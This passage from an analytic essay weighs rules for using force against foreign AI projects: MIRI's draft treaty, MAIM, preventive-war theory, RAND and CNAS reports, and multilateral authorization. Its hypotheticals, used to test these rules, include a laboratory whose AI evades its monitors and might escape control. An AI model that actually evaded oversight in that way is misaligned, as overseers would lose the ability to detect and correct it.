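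This would probably leave few cases for Article XII. It wouldn't eliminate them, since an outsider might find ways to train dangerous AI with fewer chips, though MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. The pressure also makes consent to the treaty less free when a government joins to avoid losing its chips.

### Attack first, review later

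Article XII gives the power to act to "a State Party", so any member government can gather the evidence, judge it credible, decide there is no time for sanctions, and then attack without a vote. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for complaints will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

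The main argument for this is speed, and it has some merit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At the same rate, 1,600 of them would reach the prohibited limit in a week, and the complaint and inspection could easily take that long. Once training is finished, the owner can copy the model elsewhere, and destroying the data center may achieve little. A vote could also give the target time to prepare, especially if it had an ally on the Council.

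But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current methods, which leaves some room for error. A country that has just crossed it is therefore unlikely to be days away from superintelligence, and there should usually be time to vote. The book's draft already has a suitable procedure for urgent changes to technical rules, in which the Council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then decides by majority. Using this procedure for military attacks would delay them by about a day.

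Acting alone is easier to defend if a coalition discovers a project very late, when it is already far past the limit and a day's delay might matter. Article XII doesn't limit the exception to such cases, and "time-sensitive" could describe almost any training run in progress.

The exception is also easy to abuse. A government could exaggerate weak evidence to justify destroying a competitor's data center, or it could mistake a permitted project for a prohibited one. The Council might condemn the attack a month later, but the data center would already be destroyed and people might be dead. Under the later draft, the United States or China could block even the condemnation. It would be better to require a vote before any physical attack unless the Council couldn't possibly meet in time. Some states would ignore this requirement, but they would be breaking the agreement more clearly than under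 the present text.

### A common rule or each state's own judgment

Under MAIM, states also threaten sabotage, but each decides for itself what counts as a destabilizing project. The treaty sets one limit that also binds the states enforcing it. If the United States bombed a data center for exceeding 10²⁴ operations, it couldn't then exceed that limit at home. That would make it harder to accuse the United States of using safety as an excuse to protect its lead.

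A numerical limit is also easier to apply than a rule against starting an intelligence recursion. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI warns that a state could approach a vague red line in small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. It recommends earlier limits that rivals can monitor, such as caps on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a state may concentrate in data centers. The treaty takes much the same approach.

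Applying the same rules to every state would still leave some with better AI than others. Both drafts let owners keep using models they trained before the halt, including models far above the new limit. A country that had no such models when the treaty took effect couldn't train one, and might have to depend on American or Chinese companies for the best AI available. It could reasonably suspect that the leading countries had timed the halt to suit themselves.

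The leaders would also give up a lot. If the United States secretly broke the limit, Article XII would let China destroy the American data center responsible, and the United States would already have promised not to retaliate. Neither government seems likely to sign that today, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with information sharing and working up to a halt in stages. MAIM doesn't require a signed agreement, which is a considerable advantage if the treaty never comes into force.

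MIRI responds that governments would cooperate if they understood the danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to the alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that such an alliance exists to defeat a threat and not merely to deter it, because some powerful actors will want superintelligence too badly to be deterred. The agreement's commentary puts more emphasis on deterrence and calls the threat of force a "deterrence regime", but the two positions are compatible if the threat of force deters most governments and actual force stops the rest.

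The wartime comparison helps explain why MIRI worries so little about the consent of outsiders, since countries at war don't seek their enemies' consent. But Germany had invaded its neighbors, while a country outside an AI treaty might only have let a company train a large model. Under Article XII, a single government could still decide that this justified an attack.

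## Prevention by a single power

Under some strategic arguments, a government facing a decisive shift of power toward a rival may stop the rival's project alone, without anyone's approval. It would not have to explain itself afterward, whereas a treaty member that attacks a data center on its own judgment must answer to the other members. Few writers on AI defend this as a general policy, but governments have endorsed the underlying idea before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries first, according to a RAND study of preemptive and preventive strategy. Israel acted on a similar idea when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

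For AI, the argument depends on the premise that coming second would be intolerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong case for this premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive advantage even over a nuclear-armed state, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and millions of mouse-sized drones could disable the state's other nuclear forces. He concluded that the United States must build superintelligence first. A government that believed him but expected to come second might decide to attack.

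### The commitment problem

A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, which political scientists call the commitment problem. The leading state could promise not to abuse its new power, and this would be much better for everyone than a war, but it could not guarantee that it would keep the promise. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, gave the general argument its standard form in 1995.

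Suppose two states share influence worth 100 points equally, and one is about to build an AI that will let it take 90. If they went to war today, each would have an even chance of winning all 100 points, and each would lose 15 points to the damage. The declining state can expect 35 points from fighting now and only 10 from waiting. Both states would do better than in a war if they agreed to give the rising state 60 points and the declining state 40. But the declining state fights anyway, because it expects that the rising state could take 90 once it has its AI, whatever it had agreed to.

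The rising state's leaders may sincerely mean to honor the deal, but they can't bind their successors, or even themselves once their situation has changed. Most promises between states hold partly because the injured side can retaliate. If one state gained what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, nobody could punish it for breaking its word, so its rivals would have much less reason to trust its promises.

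Even so, many power shifts pass without a war. Dong Sun Lee, in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and found that the declining state's military strategy correctly predicted most outcomes. War was likely if that state had a maneuver strategy, which aims to win quickly by outmoving the enemy, but the shift passed peacefully if it had an attrition strategy, which aims to wear the enemy down. Twelve cases aren't many, and none involved two nuclear powers. But if Lee is right, a state is more likely to attack when it thinks it can win quickly, and a cyberattack on a rival's laboratory might seem to offer a quick win.

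### When an attack pays

A simple model shows what a government would have to believe before attacking. Let *s* be the chance that the rival's project would cause the feared loss if nobody interfered, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the attack.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *s* × *L*. If it attacks, it pays *C* and still suffers the loss whenever the attack fails to prevent it, so its expected loss is *C* + *s* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Attacking is better when

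*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a project could cause a government to lose 30, and attacking it would lose the government 10 and have an even chance of working. If the government puts *s*, the probability that the project causes the loss, at 0.9, the expected benefit of attacking is 13.5. That is more than 10, so the attack is worthwhile. A government that agrees about everything else but puts *s* at 0.3 expects a benefit of only 4.5 and should hold back. The break-even value of *s* is about 0.67.

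This suggests a partial answer to the commitment problem. The rising state's promise doesn't have to be completely believable, as long as it brings the rival's estimate below the break-even point. In this example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which explores how the United States could reassure its adversaries, similarly argues that merely raising their confidence that a much stronger America wouldn't trample them might keep them from starting a preventive war.

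The calculation changes if the loss is nearly infinite, as it might seem to someone who fears extinction or permanent subjugation. If *L* is a million and the cost is still 10, a 1-in-500 chance that the project causes the loss and a 1-in-100 chance that an attack prevents it give the attack an expected benefit of 20, twice its cost. A large enough loss will favor attack however small the two chances are, provided neither is zero and the cost stays limited.

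Fearon objects to this way of thinking in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that if people may credit AGI with any power physics allows, they can imagine endless threats with no defense against any of them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. He takes this as a reason to ask what AGI could not do. For instance, a disarming nuclear strike would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand.

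Attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, so it's also a mistake to hold the attack's harm at 10 while letting the loss grow without limit. If that war would be as bad as the loss the attack is meant to prevent, *L* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Ignoring smaller harms, the attack is then worthwhile only if *s* × *q* is greater than the chance that it starts a nuclear war. In the last example, that chance would have to be below 1 in 50,000, which nobody could promise about bombing China or the United States. Someone who thinks humanity would recover from a nuclear war but not from a hostile superintelligence can still favor the attack, but they need to defend that comparison.

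The model also leaves out alternatives to attacking or doing nothing, such as negotiating or preparing defenses. It assumes that an attack prevents a loss permanently, but an attack might only delay the project. It also omits the possibility that an attack could raise *s* if the rival rebuilt in secret and became more hostile.

### What the RAND study found

Burdette and Demelash developed a more detailed framework at RAND. Their working paper appeared in May 2025, with a later version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables that shape the pressure to attack:

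- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the available means of prevention would work;
- how much those means would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

In the simple model, the expected shift and the expectation of conflict both affect *s* and *L*, while the other items on the list correspond to *q* and *C*. The expectation of conflict is listed separately because a government that trusts its rival has much less to fear from the rival's strength.

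Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world may make war more likely, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy too.

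Doubt that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage may already be preventing some attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss such an advantage as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. The same complacency could make them underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. Doubt will probably prevent fewer attacks as AI improves and leaders find a decisive advantage easier to believe in.

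The RAND analysis considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI may also have better weapons and cyber tools, which would make its attack easier and more likely to succeed. The state that is behind would be attacking an opponent that might soon be much stronger. This finding suggests that if the United States gets AGI first, an American attack on China's project is at least as great a concern as a Chinese attack on the American one.

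"Low" is a judgment, since there have been no AGI races from which to calculate a probability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar judgment, finding it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It considers this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The probability could therefore be low overall but high in the few months when it matters.

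### Stokes's report and what he recommended

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* is about what governments would do in such a period. Stokes doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and then examines the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other doesn't.
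4. Both states have AGI.

The case for stopping a project is most urgent in the second phase. By the third, the state that is behind can only try to damage, copy or limit an AGI that already exists, while the leader may be tempted to keep its rival from catching up. Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then attack too early, against a project that was never going to succeed, or find out that it had missed its chance.

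Stokes considers several options for the state that is behind, which he calls the "laggard state." It could steal or reverse engineer the leader's system. Stokes thinks the United States could justify this against China, legally and normatively, by pointing to China's alleged theft of American technology, though he notes that American intelligence agencies haven't organized themselves for that kind of spying in decades. The laggard could also sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

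The laggard could also bomb the data centers. Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. Although the United States is currently months ahead, he includes this option because China might make a surprise breakthrough. In that case, he wants the US government to consider strikes, including before China finishes its AGI.

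He formally recommends only that the government rehearse such a decision in an exercise. Planners would have to work out which facilities to attack, what to attack them with, and how likely the attack would be to start a general war. They might well conclude that no good option exists, so even opponents of strikes have some reason to want the exercise.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads a group through an AI crisis. The choice of participants could strongly affect the results of such exercises. If the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash identify make leaders more willing to attack, an exercise full of people who hold them would probably make intervention look more attractive than it should.

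At an online event on September 3, a week after the report came out, Stokes called on the United States to start preparing for extreme measures, including espionage and strikes on Chinese data centers, according to SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. He wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what evidence would justify such steps. This is closer to operational planning than the exercise is, but he did not call for an attack.

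Some headlines turned Stokes's proposal to study and prepare for an attack into a proposal to carry one out. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that instruction to a "Former Obama Admin Official", and China.com's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) announced that an American think tank had proposed military strikes. Stokes does want the government to consider that option, but the headlines left out his warning about war.

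### The case for acting alone

Suppose again that a laboratory's managers are ignoring signs that their AI is evading control. A rival government's spy there reports that a recursion will begin in four days. The government can disable the site with a cyberattack that will probably work and hurt no one. It can't show other states its evidence without exposing the spy, and if it asks many of them for approval, the laboratory may find out and move the work.

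Other governments also have a reason to stall. They would all benefit if someone stopped the project, but each would prefer that someone else face the retaliation. A state that waited for them to commit could lose its chance to act, even if they all privately hoped it would. If that state is right about the danger, it would be strange to say that it must allow a catastrophe because the others held back.

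This is a strong argument for acting alone in that case, but the case favors an attack by assuming that the threat is nearly certain, the attack will probably work and its downsides are small. A real government would have to estimate all of these from secret and incomplete reports, probably while its own companies were competing with the target. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centers over how someone might or might not use them later. That judgment would be too harsh for the imagined cyberattack, but it is fair for bombing a data center because of a forecast.

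Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would allow security threats in extreme cases, but from a coalition rather than a single state. He distinguishes these threats from a preemptive strike because they are tied to violations of well-defined safety standards. A state acting alone may also have a standard, but it can write it after choosing the target. That's a serious defect even if the government is honest, because the rival can't know what it has to do to avoid an attack.

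### The same reasoning in a rival's hands

The argument that a state may attack whenever it reasonably expects another state's AI to leave it defenseless applies to every state, not only the United States. At the moment it would be more useful to China, because the United States is ahead. An American strategist who defends the principle is therefore also defending a Chinese attack on American laboratories, at least if Chinese leaders believe what Aschenbrenner believes.

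*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against an American race to superintelligence on the grounds that, if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage, China has a strong reason to stop the project. In one war game about such a race, the players in second place regularly entered direct military conflict. Gathering the work in one place to protect it from spies would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

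The two fears reinforce each other. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Knowing this, the rival has more reason to attack first. In the simple model, each side's willingness to attack raises the other's estimate of *s*, and both could pass the break-even point even if neither wants a war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*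 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar dilemma in the choice of whether to speed up development. These results show that two governments can reason correctly from the same beliefs and both end up worse off, but they depend on the payoffs the modelers chose, so they can't show that real governments will behave this way.

A defender of American action could reply that a democracy would use superintelligence more responsibly, which might make an American monopoly less bad but won't reassure a Chinese government that expects to lose everything. Fearon argues, more fundamentally, that if AGI really brought godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. The premise that makes a rival's project intolerable would then count against the attacker's project too.

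This objection is weaker against the fear of losing control, since that fear applies to every country's AI. Root also finds that adding shared dangers, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. But if the United States cited loss of control to justify disabling a Chinese data center while letting its own laboratories do the same work, it would have no principled grounds to object if China disabled theirs.

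## Force only with multilateral authorization

One way to avoid that double standard is to bar any state from deciding alone that another state's technology justifies an attack. On this view, a state must first persuade a body that represents many states, above all the UN Security Council, and must hold back if it fails.

The main texts for this view date from 2004 and concern weapons of mass destruction, not AI. They respond to the strike-first policy that the United States adopted after September 11 and to its 2003 invasion of Iraq without the UN Security Council's approval. Several critics agreed that a preventive attack could sometimes be right. Whitley Kaufman argues in *What's Wrong with Preventive War?* (2005) that commonsense morality and the just war tradition both permit war against a future threat, but only if the Security Council authorizes it.

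### Why a state shouldn't judge its own case

A government that fears a rival is a poor judge of the threat that rival poses. In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban points out that reasonable people will disagree about a distant threat even when they have the same evidence, and that people are rarely rational when the stakes are very high. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years. Once a preventive war starts, nobody can find out whether the prediction behind it was correct. With an AI project, the laboratory's managers also may not know what their system will be able to do.

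Governments can also lie about a threat, and Luban thinks the Iraq war shows the danger. But he puts more weight on the problems that remain when a government is honest. Matthew Lister adds in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011) that a state considering preventive war has incentives to get the answer wrong.

A government that bombs the wrong data center kills another country's technicians and guards, who had no say in the decision to attack. Lister argues that civilian deaths are much more certain than the need for a preventive attack ever will be, so the attacker should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

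A High-Level Panel that advised the UN secretary-general wrote of unilateral preventive force in 2004 that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Luban tests a rule by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. A general right of preventive war does badly on this test because it would have let either superpower strike first during the Cold War whenever it saw a good opportunity.

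The permission can even create the threat it is supposed to address, by setting off the spiral of fear that Brundage describes. Henry Shue, in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), explains how a rule against striking first restrains this spiral. Where states almost never strike first, each rival can wait without much fear of attack, and knows that the other can too.

Shue makes an exception for terrorists who would try to kill you whatever you did, because their plans don't depend on yours. An AI that had escaped control might be similar. But the attack would hit a laboratory in a state whose government responds to what its rivals do, so the exception doesn't help much here.

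Luban himself doesn't require the Council's approval in every case. He would let a threatened state attack a rogue state, meaning one with a militaristic, violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. Only the likely victim may attack, and the danger must come from the target's intentions.

This exception would cover very few AI projects. Luban's test requires an intent to harm, which a laboratory that might lose control of its AI doesn't have. He worries that if intentions didn't matter, a country that emitted enough greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target. The fear of dominance comes closer to passing the test if the rival plans to use its AI for conquest, but economic dominance isn't enough. Luban notes that a right to prevent economic threats could have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

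Luban also warns against adding up small risks until they look like a certainty. If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80% after a little over 15 years. Luban thinks it would be absurd to call such an attack imminent, because a 10% annual chance suggests that the rival probably has no plan to attack. Similarly, a forecast that some laboratory will probably start an intelligence recursion within 15 years does not show that the threat is imminent. A government would need evidence about what the specific laboratory it wants to target is planning.

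### Taking the case to the Security Council

The High-Level Panel's answer was to leave the law of self-defense alone and send preventive cases to the Security Council. The Council can authorize force against a threat that is still distant, so a state with good arguments and good evidence should present them there. The panel recommended that the Council ask five questions before it agrees:

- Is the threat serious and clear enough to justify force?
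- Is the main purpose to stop that threat?
- Have the states involved explored every peaceful option?
- Is the planned force the minimum necessary?
- Is it likely to work, without doing more harm than inaction would?

A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objects that the panel assumes right-thinking people everywhere will identify the same threats. Such people don't agree about superintelligence. But the panel didn't expect its questions to produce automatic agreement, and disagreement about a threat is a reason to have a procedure. The Stanley Center reported that participants in a consultation for the panel mostly agreed that a state acting preventively has a special burden to get multilateral support, one that a state under attack doesn't have.

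The panel's argument about time is weaker. The panel reasoned that if a threat isn't imminent and the Council refuses to authorize force, there must be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to consider force again. This doesn't follow if the chance to stop the threat will disappear before the threat arrives, as might happen once a recursion has begun and the laboratory has copied the AI elsewhere.

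The problem of when to allow preventive force is older than AI. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane observe that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that Germany was harder to stop by then. They wanted a procedure that would prevent unjustified attacks while still allowing justified ones.

### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

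Buchanan and Keohane base their argument on the human rights of everyone affected, including people in the target state. They think the existing system is too strict because a single veto can block a justified attack, and too lax because nobody has to answer for an unjustified attack that the Security Council approves. They propose a scheme with five steps.

1. **Evidence.** The state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of states and presents its evidence to the Security Council. It also agrees in advance to an impartial review.
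2. **Vote.** The Council debates the evidence and the alternatives, and then decides.
3. **Review.** After the attack, an impartial commission examines whether the attacker's claims were accurate and whether it used proportionate force.
4. **Penalties.** If the commission finds against the attacker, the attacker pays compensation or accepts other sanctions. If it finds that the attacker was right, the states that opposed the attack can face sanctions instead.
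5. **Fallback.** If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own hearings and reviews.

The review goes well beyond the UN Charter's requirement that a state report its own acts of self-defense to the Council. An unfavorable report currently has no consequences. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the attacker put money in escrow beforehand so that it can't refuse to pay. The United States and Iran used escrow this way when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. Buchanan and Keohane would also have the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the commission and its findings as procedural, which would prevent the attacker from vetoing criticism of itself. The later draft of MIRI's treaty lacks this protection.

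The scheme can be applied to the laboratory whose managers are ignoring signs that their AI evades control. In this hypothetical case, the laboratory is in a rich country without a veto. The United States wants to disable the site's power supply, and its spies have copies of the test results and of the managers' order to go ahead.

The United States would first have to specify which threat would justify force. Benjamin Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) describes later work in which Buchanan defends preventive force against people who wrongfully impose a dire risk on others, but not force that merely preserves a favorable balance of power. Starting recursive self-improvement with an AI that evades its monitors could well count as imposing such a risk, but threatening America's lead would not. Buchanan's test therefore suits someone who fears loss of control much better than Luban's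 does, because a reckless builder can impose a terrible risk without intending harm.

The United States would then deposit, say, $10 billion and present the test results. The laboratory's government could call the results fake, explain them or invite inspectors. An inspection might settle the matter without an attack. That would be a good result even if the Council never voted.

If the Council approved and the attack went ahead, the commission would visit the site afterward. It could check whether the tests were genuine and whether the managers had given the order, but not whether the AI would have escaped, because the attack would have prevented the recursion. At best, it could assess whether the American forecast was reasonable given the evidence, which would be hard when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

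If the commission found that the United States had exaggerated, the $10 billion would go toward compensation. If it found the American claims sound, the states that had stood aside might have to help pay for repairs or for inspectors to watch the laboratory. The penalties could not be collected if the Council refused to act and the AI then destroyed civilization.

Even in ordinary cases, the penalties would deter some governments more than others. A government that only wanted to protect its companies would probably hesitate to deposit $10 billion and let strangers examine its evidence, but one that sincerely expected human extinction would not. The scheme is therefore better at stopping governments that lie than those that are sincerely mistaken, and Luban considers honest error the more fundamental problem. The hearing might correct some of these errors, but Lister doubts that it would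 correct many. He expects a state considering war to withhold some of what it knows, and he sees no guarantee that a group will reason better than its members.

It's also unclear why a powerful state would submit to any of this. According to Banta, Buchanan answers that such a state needs credibility and allies. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That's a good incentive to seek approval for a large war. But a cyberattack on a laboratory costs very little by comparison, so the attacker needs other countries' money much less.

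### The veto problem

The imagined laboratory was in a country without a veto, but the projects that worry strategists most are in the United States and China. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either can block a resolution against itself. A rule that allows force only with the Council's approval would protect the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, while leaving almost every other country open to attack. This is the most serious objection to the view, and its defenders have three main replies.

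One argument is that the veto exists to prevent war between great powers. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist I. L. Claude, who in 1962 compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". Claude thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Henry Kissinger makes a related point in *The Rules on Preventive Force*. Though willing to consider preventive force in other cases, he excludes established nuclear powers, because threatening to strike them first could tempt them to strike even earlier.

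This argument is strong against bombing American or Chinese data centers, because even if the Security Council lawfully ordered the attack, the resulting war might be just as bad. It is weaker against disabling a laboratory quietly and without casualties, which might not start a war. And someone who expects the laboratory to cause extinction will object that avoiding a war doesn't help if everyone dies anyway.

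Another reply is that other bodies could supply some of the missing authority. Ivo Daalder, in *Pushing the UN to Act When It Must*, goes further, arguing that when a few states such as Russia or China block the Council, the responsibility to act passes to the democracies. Buchanan and Keohane also proposed a coalition of democracies as a fallback. For AI, this arrangement would be badly lopsided. The coalition might approve an attack on a Chinese laboratory, but it is hard to imagine its members approving one on an American laboratory, however reckless that laboratory's work was.

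Buchanan and Keohane later turned against the idea, at least for humanitarian intervention. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they still deny that only the Security Council could legitimately authorize force. But they expect China and Russia to see a democratic coalition as a hostile alliance, which could strengthen militant nationalism in both countries and damage cooperation on other problems. In a conflict over AI projects, those problems would include AI safety.

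Buchanan and Keohane prefer that a state consent to intervention in advance. A fragile democracy would sign a contract letting chosen partners intervene if someone overthrew its government by force. A similar contract for AI might let named states shut down a laboratory if its AI evaded control and the host government failed to act. This resembles the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, and it avoids the veto because the target has already agreed. However, Buchanan and Keohane would let a legitimate government revoke its consent at will. A government could therefore sign while its laboratories were years from a recursion and withdraw when they got close, though its withdrawal would at least warn the other states.

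The remaining reply is that deadlock doesn't entitle anyone to act alone, just as a hung jury doesn't entitle the prosecutor to punish the defendant. The High-Level Panel concedes that the Security Council has often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, but says the remedy is to improve it. Buchanan and Keohane are more willing to bypass the Council, but they still want another institution, rather than a single state, to make the decision.

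The comparison with a jury is only partly reassuring, because an acquitted defendant usually can't endanger the whole world. If a laboratory really is about to cause a catastrophe, following the rule will sometimes mean letting it happen. The panel itself wrote that referring a violation to the Council and getting no action is worse than not referring it at all.

A defender of the rule has to accept this drawback and argue that the alternative would be worse over many cases. Suppose that over several decades governments see 20 projects that look about to cause a catastrophe, but only one is, and attacking it has an even chance of stopping it. Suppose each attack also has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe. Attacking all 20 would prevent half a catastrophe on average but cause 0.6 nuclear wars. If there were only 10 such projects, still including the one real threat,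 the attacks would cause an average of 0.3 wars, and attacking would be better.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The case for the rule depends on how many false alarms there would be for each real one, and the count has to include every government's. An American strategist who trusts American intelligence must also ask how often Beijing, Moscow and others would be wrong. I don't see how anyone could be confident that there would be few false alarms for each real one.

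Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, doubts that requiring an international body's permission would help enough. He argues that rules about force work best when they draw a bright line, and that a rule allowing some preventive attacks leaves room for controversial and biased judgments. The Security Council's own decision would have this problem, since its members would be judging a forecast. But other states could easily check whether the Council had authorized an attack, so they would at least know when an attacker had broken the rule.

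### Secret operations

Requiring multilateral authorization assumes that a state can argue for an attack before carrying it out. A state planning covert sabotage cannot do this, because asking for approval could alert the laboratory and expose the spy. If the laboratory is American or Chinese, its own government sits on the UN Security Council and would see the evidence.

A closed session wouldn't solve this. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* notes that the Council's most important negotiations take place in secret, but 15 governments are too many to trust with the name of a spy. The Council could instead approve a type of action, such as disabling a named site without loss of life, and leave the method and timing to the attacker. That would protect the operation better than a full public hearing, but it wouldn't protect the source of the evidence, and the laboratory would still know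 that an attack was coming.

The other possibility is to act first and account for it afterward. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), Keohane distinguishes authorization, which gives someone the right to act, from accountability, which requires that others can get information about the act and impose sanctions for it. An emergency rule could waive prior authorization but keep accountability, for example by requiring the saboteur to report to an impartial commission within 30 days and hand over its evidence under seal. Ruth Grant and Keohane point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2004) that the prospect of sanctions can restrain people before they act.

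But this works only if the saboteur expects someone to find out. If the laboratory takes the damage for an accident, the saboteur can say nothing and avoid review. Governments have most reason to hide the operations that most need outside scrutiny, those with weak evidence or selfish motives. A duty to report would mainly bind governments that were fairly confident they could defend what they had done.

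Domestic oversight is better than nothing. A legislative committee with access to secrets could question the intelligence service and cut its budget. However, it would answer to the saboteur's own citizens, who might welcome a six-month setback to a foreign competitor. Nobody would represent the people in the target country, who would suffer from a mistake.

Grant and Keohane (2005) reject the use of "accountability" to describe unilateral force, because accountability requires standards that both sides recognize and a recognized right to enforce them. A government that secretly sabotages a reckless laboratory meets neither condition if the laboratory has never agreed to any limits. The sabotage might still be justified on other grounds.

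### Whether to tolerate lesser sabotage

Someone who rejects unilateral bombing must still decide whether to allow unilateral malware attacks. A strict rule would forbid all unauthorized force and sabotage. A looser rule would forbid missile strikes and other violent attacks but tolerate limited interference, such as corrupting a training run or briefly cutting a data center's power. The looser rule would keep some of the lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder and remove the upper ones.

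The tolerant rule has practical advantages. States already sabotage one another in secret every year, and they might take a ban on bombing more seriously if it didn't also cover sabotage. The moral argument is also weaker when nobody dies, since killing is much of what makes a mistaken preventive war wrong. If a government wrongly delays a harmless project by a month, it can pay for the damage.

But two of the reasons against acting alone still apply. The saboteur is judging its own case, and its rivals can claim the same permission. American laboratories would have to expect constant interference from China, Russia and anyone else with capable hackers, each acting on its own idea of what was dangerous.

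A tolerant rule would also push governments toward the least accountable method. If they had to argue publicly for a missile strike but could use malware without telling anyone, they would choose malware, even when an open accusation might have persuaded the laboratory to stop. Malware is an improvement over a missile strike but not over an accusation.

Luban tests a rule by considering what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. This test favors the strict version, even though states would sometimes break it. If most states complied, laboratories would be safer from rival governments, and governments would have less reason to fear their rivals' secret work. The tolerant version is easier to defend as a compromise while governments can't verify compliance with anything stricter.

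Such a compromise would need limits based on effects, since malware that makes a power plant explode can kill people just as a bomb can. It could allow interference without authorization only if the interference was reversible, endangered nobody and stayed within the suspected project. Cutting a city's power to stop one data center would then need the same authorization as an air strike.

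## Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Even a strict authorization rule allows someone to order an attack on an AI project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes instead that the great powers renounce such attacks and protect their projects well enough that an attack would achieve little. He calls this plan Resilient Equilibrium and offers it as an alternative to MAIM, whose threats he considers neither credible nor stable.

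### Resilient Equilibrium

The plan would start with the United States and China formally committing not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington could make this official doctrine. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that others don't conclude it means to subjugate them.

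He doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. A state that broke its promise through covert sabotage would also be hard to catch. The pledge would probably do more to prevent missile strikes and open cyberattacks, where everyone would notice a breach.

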